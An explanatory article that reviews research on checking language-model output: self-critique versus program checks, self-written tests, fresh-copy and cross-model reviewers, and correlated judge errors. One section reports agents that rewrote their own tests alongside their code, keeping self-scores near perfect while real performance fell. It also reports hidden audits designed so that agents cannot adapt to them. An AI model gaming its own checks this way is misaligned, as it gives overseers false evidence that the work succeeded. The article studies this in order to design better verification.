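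The written critiques also contained errors. In graph colouring, GPT-4 cited connections that didn't exist and often missed the real conflict. In the planning tasks, it was often wrong about whether a move was allowed. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes calculated the right value and still gave the wrong verdict.

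### Detailed feedback against more guesses

When a program checks a model's answers in a loop, the model gets both feedback and extra attempts. To separate the effects of the two, Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback. They sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 reached the attempt limit. They also took a majority vote over 15 answers, which uses the extra attempts without an outside check.

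| Puzzle | One answer | Majority vote of 15 | Up to 15 guesses, program picks | Up to 25 guesses, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 14 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 42 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 4 | 9 | 14 |

Taking a vote among the extra guesses added almost nothing, but checking them with a program made them useful. For graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh guesses did about as well as 15 rounds with feedback. Fresh guesses also use fewer tokens, because each prompt in the feedback loop includes the whole history, so the loop's total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

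Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback made little difference, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh guesses. The same kind of message didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, which has identical logic but unfamiliar names. This suggests that a detailed error report helps only if the generator can use it, and GPT-4 apparently needed the familiar names to do so.

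The generator also limits what any judge can achieve, because even a perfect judge can only pick a right answer that the generator has produced. If every guess at the Game of 24 had an independent 5% chance of being right, 15 guesses would solve 54% of the puzzles. The actual figure was 28%, because GPT-4 had almost no chance on some puzzles and a good chance on others.

The puzzle prompt contains all the rules and numbers, so the Bayes risk is already zero and the program can only reduce excess risk, by calculating reliably. A better model could close much of the gap on tasks like these by checking its own work more carefully. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the false rejection rates above don't describe newer models. Newer models have already done well when reviewing their own answers to logical formulas.

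### Systems built around outside critics

Stechly and colleagues recommend LLM-Modulo, a design from Kambhampati and colleagues in which a language model suggests solutions and outside critics decide whether to accept them. Few real tasks have one program that can check everything, so the design allows several partial critics, each with its own criteria. For a travel plan, one critic might add up the costs and another look up train times. The system treats a plan as verified when every critic accepts it.

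Adding a critic can catch more bad plans but can also reject more good ones, so requiring all of them to approve a plan is safe only if they rarely reject good plans. If three critics each accept 90% of good plans and make their errors independently, all three will accept only 73% of good plans, and the system will send the other 27% back for revision.

In CRITIC, a framework by Gou and colleagues, the model writes the critique but uses outside tools to check its claims. Gou and colleagues also ran it without the tools. The model was still prompted to criticise and revise, so the two versions differ only in the outside result. According to Stechly and colleagues, the CRITIC team was the first to notice that self-critique can do worse than a sound verifier.

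### Checks that supply a missing fact

Ao and colleagues tested what happens when the model lacks a fact, which puzzles can't show. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they asked questions about invented facts, which a model couldn't have learned in training. A lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. In the same experiments, access to Wikipedia lowered accuracy on exam questions from 90.7% to 87.2%, but the model already knew most of those answers.

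Both results fit the theory, including Corollary 9, under which a non-redundant signal can lower the best achievable error. But they don't compare an outside check with self-critique, because none of the experiments' nine conditions tested self-critique. The relay in which accuracy fell to 41.2% isn't a substitute for such a test, because its later stages couldn't see the question.

The October 2026 version includes the missing comparison between reviewing service assignments with the source records and reviewing them without. Specialists read records of outside providers' availability and send short reports to a planner, which proposes an assignment or answers that none is possible.

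Neither reviewer learned whether the proposal was right. The number of correct decisions stayed at five out of eight with the reviewer who had only the reports, while the reviewer who could open the full records got all eight right.

Luck is a poor explanation for the perfect score, although eight cases would normally be too few to support much of a conclusion. The best possible decisions from the reports had an average chance of only 0.546 of being right, so even an ideal reader of the reports would get all eight right less than 1% of the time (at most 0.546⁸, or 0.8%). The direct comparison between the two reviewers is weaker evidence because they differed in only three cases. If each difference were a coin toss, the reviewer with records would win all three one time in eight.

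The setting made success likely, because the records were accurate and settled every case, and the reviewer could open as many records as there were tasks. The result shows that language agents can find and use a missing fact under these conditions. The paper's other tests support this, as all 108 final decisions were correct across 36 further cases, each run with three kinds of report. The experiment doesn't cover records that are out of date or contradict each other, as real ones may be.

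The outside check also increased the number of reads by 39%. The initial inspection averaged 5.75 reads per case, and the reviewer added 2.25. Over eight cases, the reviewer needed 18 extra reads to correct three decisions.

The number of further reads the planner needs depends on what the earlier steps pass on. Suppose a specialist can send only a single yes or no. It could answer whether one particular provider is free, which may settle the plan at once, or whether any provider is free, which lets the planner know if opening the record is worthwhile. In 24 test cases, the planner needed an average of 1.46 further reads when every specialist answered the first question, 1.58 when every specialist answered the second, and 1.00 with a calculated mix of the two.

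The order of checks also matters. In another of the paper's examples, either of two providers would complete the plan. The first is certain to be available, but reading its record costs 10. The second has a 90% chance of being available, and reading its record costs 1. Reading the second record first, and the first only if the second provider is unavailable, costs 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, compared with 10 for starting with the first.

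Ao and colleagues also prove that choosing reports to give the best immediate answers can greatly increase the number of checks needed later. For example, there might be ten dedicated resources and one backup, which is in one of 1,024 places and is needed for one request in 22. A ten-bit report can give either the status of all ten resources or the location of the backup. Reporting the statuses allows a correct answer without any check about 95% of the time, but finding the backup can then take 1,023 checks. Reporting the location gives a correct immediate answer only 52% of the time, but one check is always enough to answer the rest. A test that scores a system only on its answers before it uses a tool would score the status report higher.

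### What a failed test contributes to a repair

In programming, a failed test shows the model that its code is wrong and gives an example of the error. In early work on self-debugging, Chen, Lin and colleagues reported better repairs when a model saw its failed program together with evidence from running it. But a repair is also another attempt, which can succeed without any feedback. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared self-repair with fresh samples, using the same amount of compute for each. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) lists their study among several that attribute much of the reported gain to the strength of the model and the extra samples.

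İşcan added a control that the earlier studies mostly lacked. A prompt with feedback contains information about the error, but it also differs from a plain retry in length, layout and instructions, and any of these differences can change what a model writes. So he compared real error feedback with a placebo that kept the prompt's structure but left out the task-relevant information. He counted error content as useful only if it beat both the placebo and a version without the intervention.

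The experiment used small code models with fixed weights, and the main results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model had failed all 40 tasks in an earlier pool of samples. In each condition it wrote four programs per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one passed the public tests. The model solved 10 tasks with real error feedback and 12 with the placebo.

İşcan also trained adapters, which are small add-ons to the model, on examples of errors to test whether the information would help more in the weights than in the prompt. The model solved eight tasks with the real adapter, eight with no adapter, and ten with a placebo adapter whose training data matched errors to the wrong tasks.

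These results don't show that error content is useless, and İşcan says he did not test for equivalence. If we treat the two prompt conditions as independent samples, the 95% interval for the effect of real feedback runs from about 25 points worse than the placebo to about 15 points better. The tasks were unusually hard for the model, and only the public tests decided success. Larger models may also use feedback better, as GPT-4 did in Blocksworld.

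In every condition, tests determined which of the four programs counted, so the null result concerns the text that the model received after a failure. It is no reason to stop running tests. İşcan similarly argues that an error report fed back into the model's prompt or weights only influences the next program, which still needs an outside test.

İşcan also tested a method for deciding which tasks should get more attempts. It initially appeared to gain 6 points, but the gain vanished once he gave the comparison the same number of attempts. The share of tasks solved by at least one method rose from 27.5% with a model of 0.5 billion parameters to 60% with the larger model. İşcan treats this increase as descriptive rather than as a tested effect, but it is much bigger than any difference he found between real and placebo feedback. He also reports that, in an earlier stage of the work, none of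 26 methods for having small models find faults in their own samples did better than best-of-N sampling with the same number of outputs.

### How well a check separates right from wrong code

Whatever the model does with feedback, a check is useful for accepting or rejecting code only if right programs pass more often than wrong ones. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, measure this directly:

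γ = P(pass | right) − P(pass | wrong)

A check with γ = 1 makes no errors, and one with γ = 0 passes right and wrong code equally often. A negative γ means wrong code passes more often than right code. Since P(pass | right) is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and P(pass | wrong) is the false pass rate, γ is also 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

The published error rates for the puzzles give GPT-4 a γ as a judge of 0.69 on the Game of 24 and 0.66 on Blocksworld, but only 0.02 on Mystery Blocksworld and −0.02 on graph colouring. On the last two, its approval gave practically no information about whether an answer was right.

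Papamarkou and colleagues compared three checks on code from six models. A syntax check tests only whether the code is valid Python. Public tests run the code on the examples that come with the problem. The third check is a review by Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the problem and the code changes and replies with one word, pass or fail. Code counts as right if it passes the full set of tests, which is hidden for many of the problems.

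Haiku was also one of the six generators. For its code, the reviewer is a fresh copy of the same model, so the experiment compares a model's review of its own work with an executable test from someone else. The table shows γ for each check on Haiku's code. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, MBPP+ and HumanEval+ require writing short functions, and the SWE-Bench sets require fixing real software projects.

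| Problems | Share of Haiku's code that was right | Syntax check | Public tests | Haiku's own review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 33% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 17% | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 7% | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| MBPP+ | 79% | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| HumanEval+ | 91% | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 21% | 0.83 | – | 0.01 |
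| SWE-Bench Verified | 44% | 0.37 | – | 0.38 |

Public tests separated right from wrong code far better than Haiku's review did on the contest problems, but the two were close on MBPP+. SWE-Bench has no public tests apart from the full suite, so that comparison isn't possible there. The syntax check did surprisingly well on SWE-Bench Lite, probably because many of the failed patches weren't valid code.

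The other generators mostly show the same pattern. Across the five sets of contest problems and short functions, public tests had a higher γ than Haiku's review in 26 of the 30 pairs of a generator and a problem set. The review had the higher γ in the other four, three on MBPP+ and one on HumanEval+. For GPT-5 mini's code on MBPP+, the review had a γ of 0.26 and the public tests 0.07. Tests that cover too few cases can be less informative than a review, and audits of test suites examine how common that is.

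Three features of the study favour the tests. Haiku had to answer in one word, without working through the code first, which is a weak form of review. The public and full tests also come from the same benchmark, so if both contain the same misunderstanding of the problem, the public tests will still score well. Finally, some estimates rest on few examples. Only 7% of Haiku's code for the hard contest problems was correct, so the estimate of how often correct code passes is based on about 20 programs at most.

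Reviews may do better when the problem description points to the fault. Papamarkou and colleagues write that Haiku's review reached a γ of at least 0.7 for all six generators on HumanEvalFix, a set of short functions with bugs to repair. In the same passage, they understate the review's scores on some other problem sets, so this figure may also be unreliable.

γ also leaves out which kind of error a check makes. One check might pass 95% of right code and 45% of wrong code, while another passes 55% and 5%. Both have a γ of 0.50. If half of all code is right beforehand, a pass from the first check raises the chance to 68%, and a pass from the second raises it to 92%. A failure on the first check is much stronger evidence of a fault, since it lowers the chance to 8%, compared with 32% for the second. A team deciding whether to ship needs both pass rates.

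### Combining checks and paying for them

Papamarkou and colleagues used the pass rates to build a controller, a program that decides whether to run another check, ask for new code, run the full tests or give up. It keeps an estimate of the chance that the current code is right and updates it after every result. In terms of odds, the update after a pass is

new odds = old odds × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

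Suppose 40% of new programs are correct. A public test passes 80% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, and a reviewer passes 70% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones. A pass from the test alone raises the chance that a program is correct to 64%, and a pass from the reviewer alone raises it to 61%. If their errors are independent, a pass from both raises it to 81%, which can justify a decision that neither pass would justify alone. The gain is smaller if their errors tend to coincide.

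The controller weighs this chance against the cost of the full tests. If a correct solution is worth R, the chance that the code is right is b, and the full tests cost C, then running them has an expected value of

bR − C

A program is worth running only if b is greater than C/R. With R = 100 and C = 70, b must be greater than 0.7, and the program in the example meets this condition after passing both checks but not after passing one.

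The best strategy in the experiments depended mainly on the resources needed to run the full tests. When the full tests needed few resources, running them on every program worked best. When they needed a moderate amount, a single public test was often enough to decide which programs should go on to the full tests. The controller did best when the full tests needed a lot of resources and no single check was close to perfect. Requiring programs to pass all three checks in a fixed sequence was rarely the best choice, because it rejected too much correct code.

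Part of the controller's large lead over constant testing at high costs may come from giving up when testing isn't worth its cost. If the full tests cost as much as a correct solution is worth, running them can't produce a net gain even when the code is certainly right, so the best decision is to give up. For SWE-Bench, Papamarkou and colleagues set the cost at 90 and the reward at 100. About 21% of Haiku's patches on SWE-Bench Lite were right, so testing one without any other evidence had an expected value of 21 − 90 = −69, while giving up at once would score zero. The comparison did not include a strategy that always gives up.

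The same cost setting penalizes methods that repeat the full tests. Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than constant testing on that set, but each retry added the cost of another test run. The ranking could change if the test cost were set lower.

Measured running times suggest that outside checks are often faster than a model's review. On the contest problems, the full tests took a median of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, while Haiku's one-word review took about 1.5 to 1.7 seconds. On HumanEvalFix, the tests took 0.04 seconds and the review took 1.84. When tests run this quickly, there is little reason to ask a model whether the code will pass before running it. Tests for real software projects can take much longer. The full tests for Requests, one of the Python libraries in SWE-Bench, took a median of about 11 minutes. None of these figures include the work of writing the tests.

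The controller can also plan for repairs. It uses the measured probabilities that a new attempt will fix wrong code or break correct code, which also determine whether self-critique helps. Planning several steps ahead was better than planning one step ahead only when an attempt fixed at least about 15% of wrong programs. Below that rate, another round of repair was seldom worthwhile.

In a final experiment, Papamarkou and colleagues tested whether the controller's estimate could identify bad code from a separate agent running gpt-oss-20b. They scored each method by how much the average quality of the remaining programs improved as they discarded the most doubtful ones. On two sets of contest problems, the combined estimate averaged 0.87. The share of earlier checks the code had passed and the probability the model had given its own code both scored 0.80.

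The model's own probability therefore ranked its programs about as well as a simple count of outside results. The combined estimate's advantage came from the hard problems, where it scored 0.91 and the simple count scored 0.75. On the medium problems, the count did slightly better, scoring 0.84 to the combined estimate's 0.82. The experiment covers one agent and one model, so the size of the advantage could be quite different with others.

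## Experiments with tests and reviewers that come from the same model

Many tasks don't come with tests written by other people, so pipelines often have the model write its own tests, or give its draft to a fresh copy of the model or to a different model for review. Tests run the code and the reviewer starts without the earlier conversation, so both go beyond re-reading, but both can still repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the draft.

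### How a misreading passes its own test

When a model writes tests for its own code, it bases the expected results on its reading of the task, so one misreading can cause the same error in both the code and the tests.

Suppose the shop asks for free delivery on orders of $50 or more and a $4 charge on the rest. The shop means the price after discounts, but the request doesn't say so, and the model uses the price before discounts. The first draft also has a slip in it, "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The model then writes a test for each of these orders:

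| Price before discount | Price after discount | First draft charges | Model's test expects | Shop's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $50 | $50 | $4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $55 | $45 | Nothing | Nothing | $4 |

The test for the $50 order fails, and the model corrects the slip. All three tests then pass, although the customer with the discount still gets free delivery by mistake. If a developer later corrected the rule, the model's test for the discounted order would fail.

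The value of self-written tests therefore depends on the kind of error. Suppose that, of 100 patches, 60 are right, 25 misread the task and 15 contain slips. Every right patch passes its self-written tests, which catch 12 of the slips and none of the misreadings. Of the 88 patches that pass, 68% are right. Catching every slip would raise that figure only to 71%, because the 25 misreadings would still pass. If tests from the shop's developers caught 80% of both kinds of error, only eight wrong patches would pass, and 88% of the passing patches would be right.

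### Reflexion and CodeT

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that writes up to six unit tests for its own program, runs them and reflects on the failures before trying again. Of the programs that passed the agent's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, a similar set.

These figures give the share of passing programs that are wrong, so they don't directly measure how likely a wrong program is to pass. For example, if 80 of 100 programs are right and all 80 pass, a figure of 16.3% means that about 16 of the 20 wrong programs also pass, and the tests catch only about a fifth of the wrong ones.

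CodeT, a method from 2022, has a model write many programs and many tests for the same problem, then uses the tests to choose a program. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass the same tests. It ranks a group higher if it is large and passes many tests, because independent mistakes rarely produce the same results. This removes many slips, but if the model often misreads the problem in the same way, it can write a large group of wrong programs and many tests that they pass. In the delivery example, CodeT would choose a wrong program if most of the programs and tests used the price before discounts.

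### Whether agents solve more issues when they write tests

In 2026, coding agents often write tests without being told to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this helps. It analyses six models on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, using a simple agent that can run any command. The agent's standard prompt suggests testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

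Models that wrote tests more often didn't solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 created them on 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Agents ran their tests more often on the issues they failed to solve, probably because those issues were harder.

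Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompt and kept the model and issues the same. They told two models to write at least one new test file and two others not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Issues on which test writing changed as requested | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
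| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved before. With only one run per prompt, these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

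Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer issues. Together, they lost 113 issues and gained 91. This difference could easily be due to chance or reflect a real loss of about two points. The intervals include losses of up to about six points, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that agents do equally well without new tests.

The effect on token use was much clearer. Kimi K2 Thinking read 49.0% fewer tokens per issue when it wrote no tests, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 32.9% fewer. When GPT-5.2 had to write tests, it read 9.0% more tokens and wrote 19.8% more.

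The experiment doesn't measure the value of running code, because an agent that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try short commands. Some of the original runs also used a different version of the agent software or accessed the model through a different route, which may have affected the results.

The contents of the test files may explain why their effect was small. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more print commands, which display a value, than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print commands and five assertions. A printed value shows what the code does, but the model must still decide whether the value is right. Between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions required one exact result, which the model also had to work out from its own reading of the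 issue.

Models also differ in how well they write tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) evaluates tests by whether they cover the prompt's requirements and whether they fail when the code is deliberately broken. Better models wrote fewer tests, but their tests were more precise and caught the right failures. Writing better tests should help an agent catch more slips, but it may not help with misreadings, because a precise test of the wrong rule still passes code that follows that rule.

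### Agents that rewrite both the program and its tests

The problem can get worse when an agent keeps editing its tests along with its code. Guo and colleagues, who also proved the bound on a gate's two error rates, studied this with Atari games. Each agent started with a weak program for playing a game and a few tests of its own. Over ten rounds, it read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote both files.

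After each run, Guo and colleagues measured the final program's real score on games the agent never saw. These games included changes such as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The agent saw only its self-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is usually the share of its own tests that the program passes.

Without any protection, all 35 combinations of seven models and five games ended with self-scores of at least 0.70. In 15 of them, the program played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 had a self-score of 1.00 on every game, but its programs scored 7.4 on Breakout, where a human reference player scores 30.5, and −21 on Pong, the lowest possible score. On Seaquest, its program scored zero, compared with 68.4 for random play.

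Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one unprotected Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout.

#### The acceptance rules

Guo and colleagues compared six ways to decide whether a new version replaces the current one:

- **No protection:** the new version always replaces the old one if it runs.
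- **Stricter tests:** the agent may make its tests harder but not easier.
- **Trivial baseline:** the new program must beat a very simple one on the agent's tests.
- **Self-test gate:** the agent's tests decide, and after a rejection the system restores the previous program and tests.
- **Sealed audit:** hidden games decide, and the agent learns only whether the system accepted the new version.
- **Open audit:** hidden games decide, but the agent also sees the audit scores.

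The sealed audit plays both the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games, which are separate from those used for the final score. If b is the current program's average and c is the new one's, the system accepts the new version when

c ≥ b − δ

The allowance δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of b. The rule blocks clear declines but doesn't require an improvement. The agent receives one bit from the audit for each decision, or ten bits over ten rounds.

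The table shows the final Breakout scores. Each is an average of three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests | Trivial baseline | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Open audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
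| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The sealed audit raised every model's average score. The mean across the six models was 21.5 with the audit and 9.1 without protection. Requiring stricter tests or a win over a trivial program lowered the score for four of the six models. Neither rule compares the new program with the current one, so an agent can pass while losing a skill it already had.

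Results varied widely between runs. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's best and worst runs with the sealed audit were 52 points apart, which is more than its average. Gemini-3-Flash is the only model whose published averages and spreads rule out overlap between its runs with the sealed audit and unprotected runs.

Hiding the audit scores gave an equal or higher average for every model. Guo and colleagues conclude that hiding them is an important part of the method, because an agent that sees the scores can adapt to them. But most of the difference comes from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.5, and there were only three runs each, so the evidence for hiding the scores is weaker than the evidence for the audit itself.

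#### How much of the gain comes from the outside signal

Guo and colleagues didn't hold the number of proposed versions equal in the main table, so they ran a smaller comparison with four models in which they did. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Programs lost an average of 6.9 points from their peak without protection, 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with the sealed audit.

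In this comparison, the self-test gate gained 6.2 points and the sealed audit gained 7.7, and the self-test gate did slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Keeping an old version when a new one fails may therefore account for much of the benefit. The main table suggests the opposite, since the self-test gate did no better than no protection on average over the five models that completed it. It is therefore uncertain how much the outside signal contributes.

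On three other games, the sealed audit gave a higher final score in nine of 12 comparisons, the same score in two and a slightly lower one in the last. GPT-5.5's score on Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640, still far below the human reference of 1,669. (Its unprotected score on Ms. Pac-Man appears as 879 in one table and 779 in another, so small differences on that game deserve caution.)

The audit can also be wrong. In one run, the system accepted a new version because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The system then rejected all 19 later versions and stayed at the lower score.

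Games make an outside check unusually easy to build because every game already has a score, whereas an audit of the shop's delivery code would need someone to supply the right charges. The agents had no access to the changed conditions in the final games, so some failures reflect missing information rather than careless testing. The self-score and the game score also measure different things, and a self-score of 1.00 may only mean that the tests were easy. The results show that passing those tests is poor evidence of good play, but they don't give a false-pass rate for tests a coding agent writes from a bug report.

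### A fresh copy of the model

A fresh copy of a model doesn't see the conversation in which the copy that wrote the work settled on an interpretation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether this makes the fresh copy a better reviewer. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions.

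The measure was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly less than the fresh session. A fresh session that saw the original request as well as the work scored 23.8%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session without the request.

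Reviewing in a new conversation did better than reviewing again in the same one, but it had no clear advantage over a single ordinary review. An earlier version of the paper claimed such an advantage, but Song withdrew the claim after removing a run with doubtful records and averaging over all the remaining runs. The remaining records lack the model's raw output, and automatic matching of findings to planted errors may have missed some correct findings.

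Song also cites work by Tsui on 14 models without reasoning training. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared as someone else's text. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. A fresh session may avoid the blind spot, but Song didn't measure that directly.

A fresh copy also tends to find the same errors as the original session, and in the delivery example it might choose the same interpretation as the author.

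### A different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same planted errors to compare reviews by Claude with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. In one set of reviews, a fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh copies of Claude together found only 64, or 42.7%.

The two models' reviews overlapped more than independent reviews would have. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, but only 31% (29 of 94) of those Claude had missed. If the reviews had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85.

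Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the pieces where this comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit may therefore come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee improvement, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 of 24.0%, below Claude's score for reviewing its own work.

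Reviewer models from other companies make their own mistakes because they were trained differently. They sometimes reported that a tool or feature didn't exist, probably because they had never learned about it. By an automatic count, such gaps in knowledge and similar biases caused 9.4% of their unmatched findings.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested a much larger set of 37 open models on maths, logic and knowledge questions with known answers. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It resembles the generation-verification gap. A pipeline that generated new answers until the reviewer approved one would approach this gain.

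Self-review gave the smallest gains, and reviewers from other model families gave the largest. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from another self-review because they already check themselves while answering. Words that suggest self-checking appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

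### When models make the same mistakes

A reviewer from another model family helps less if it makes the same errors as the model it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one time in three if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

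Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too high because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Reviewers on a panel who make the same mistake can outvote those who are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the panel knew nearly all the answers, because with four options per question, 15 independent random guesses would include the right one about 98.7% of the time.

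Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In Kohli's main test, nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

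The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer counted as correct was the majority answer of 100 people. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. That some questions are hard for every judge explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Kohli also found that giving the better judges more weight recovered little of the loss.

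More recent models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes worth about 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs that tested judgements about safety, the judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

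### What a second reviewer is worth

The figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough calculation for two reviewers. Let each reviewer be wrong with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer has an error rate of p = 0.08 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, both are wrong about 4.8% of the time (0.0064 + 0.0412), compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When one reviewer is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, rather than 8%.

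A pipeline could send a case to a person whenever the two reviewers disagree. The table shows how well this would work for a reviewer with 92% accuracy when paired with each of three partners. The small open model's accuracy is the average for five such models in the same study, and its correlation of 0.07 is the average between small open models and the leading ones.

| Second reviewer | Accuracy | Correlation with the original reviewer | Original reviewer's errors exposed by disagreement | Cases sent to a person | Error rate when the two agree |
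|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer (imaginary) | 92% | 0 | 92% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 6% | 5.1% |
| Small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 55% | 35% | 5.5% |

A second leading model lowers the error rate on agreed cases from 8% to about 5%, far less than an independent reviewer would. The small model exposes more errors because it makes different mistakes, but it disagrees on a third of all cases. Low correlation is not enough to make a reviewer useful, since random answers would also be uncorrelated with any other model's.

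Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off with larger panels. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3%. They note that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and they recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers.

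### Errors that come from shared evidence

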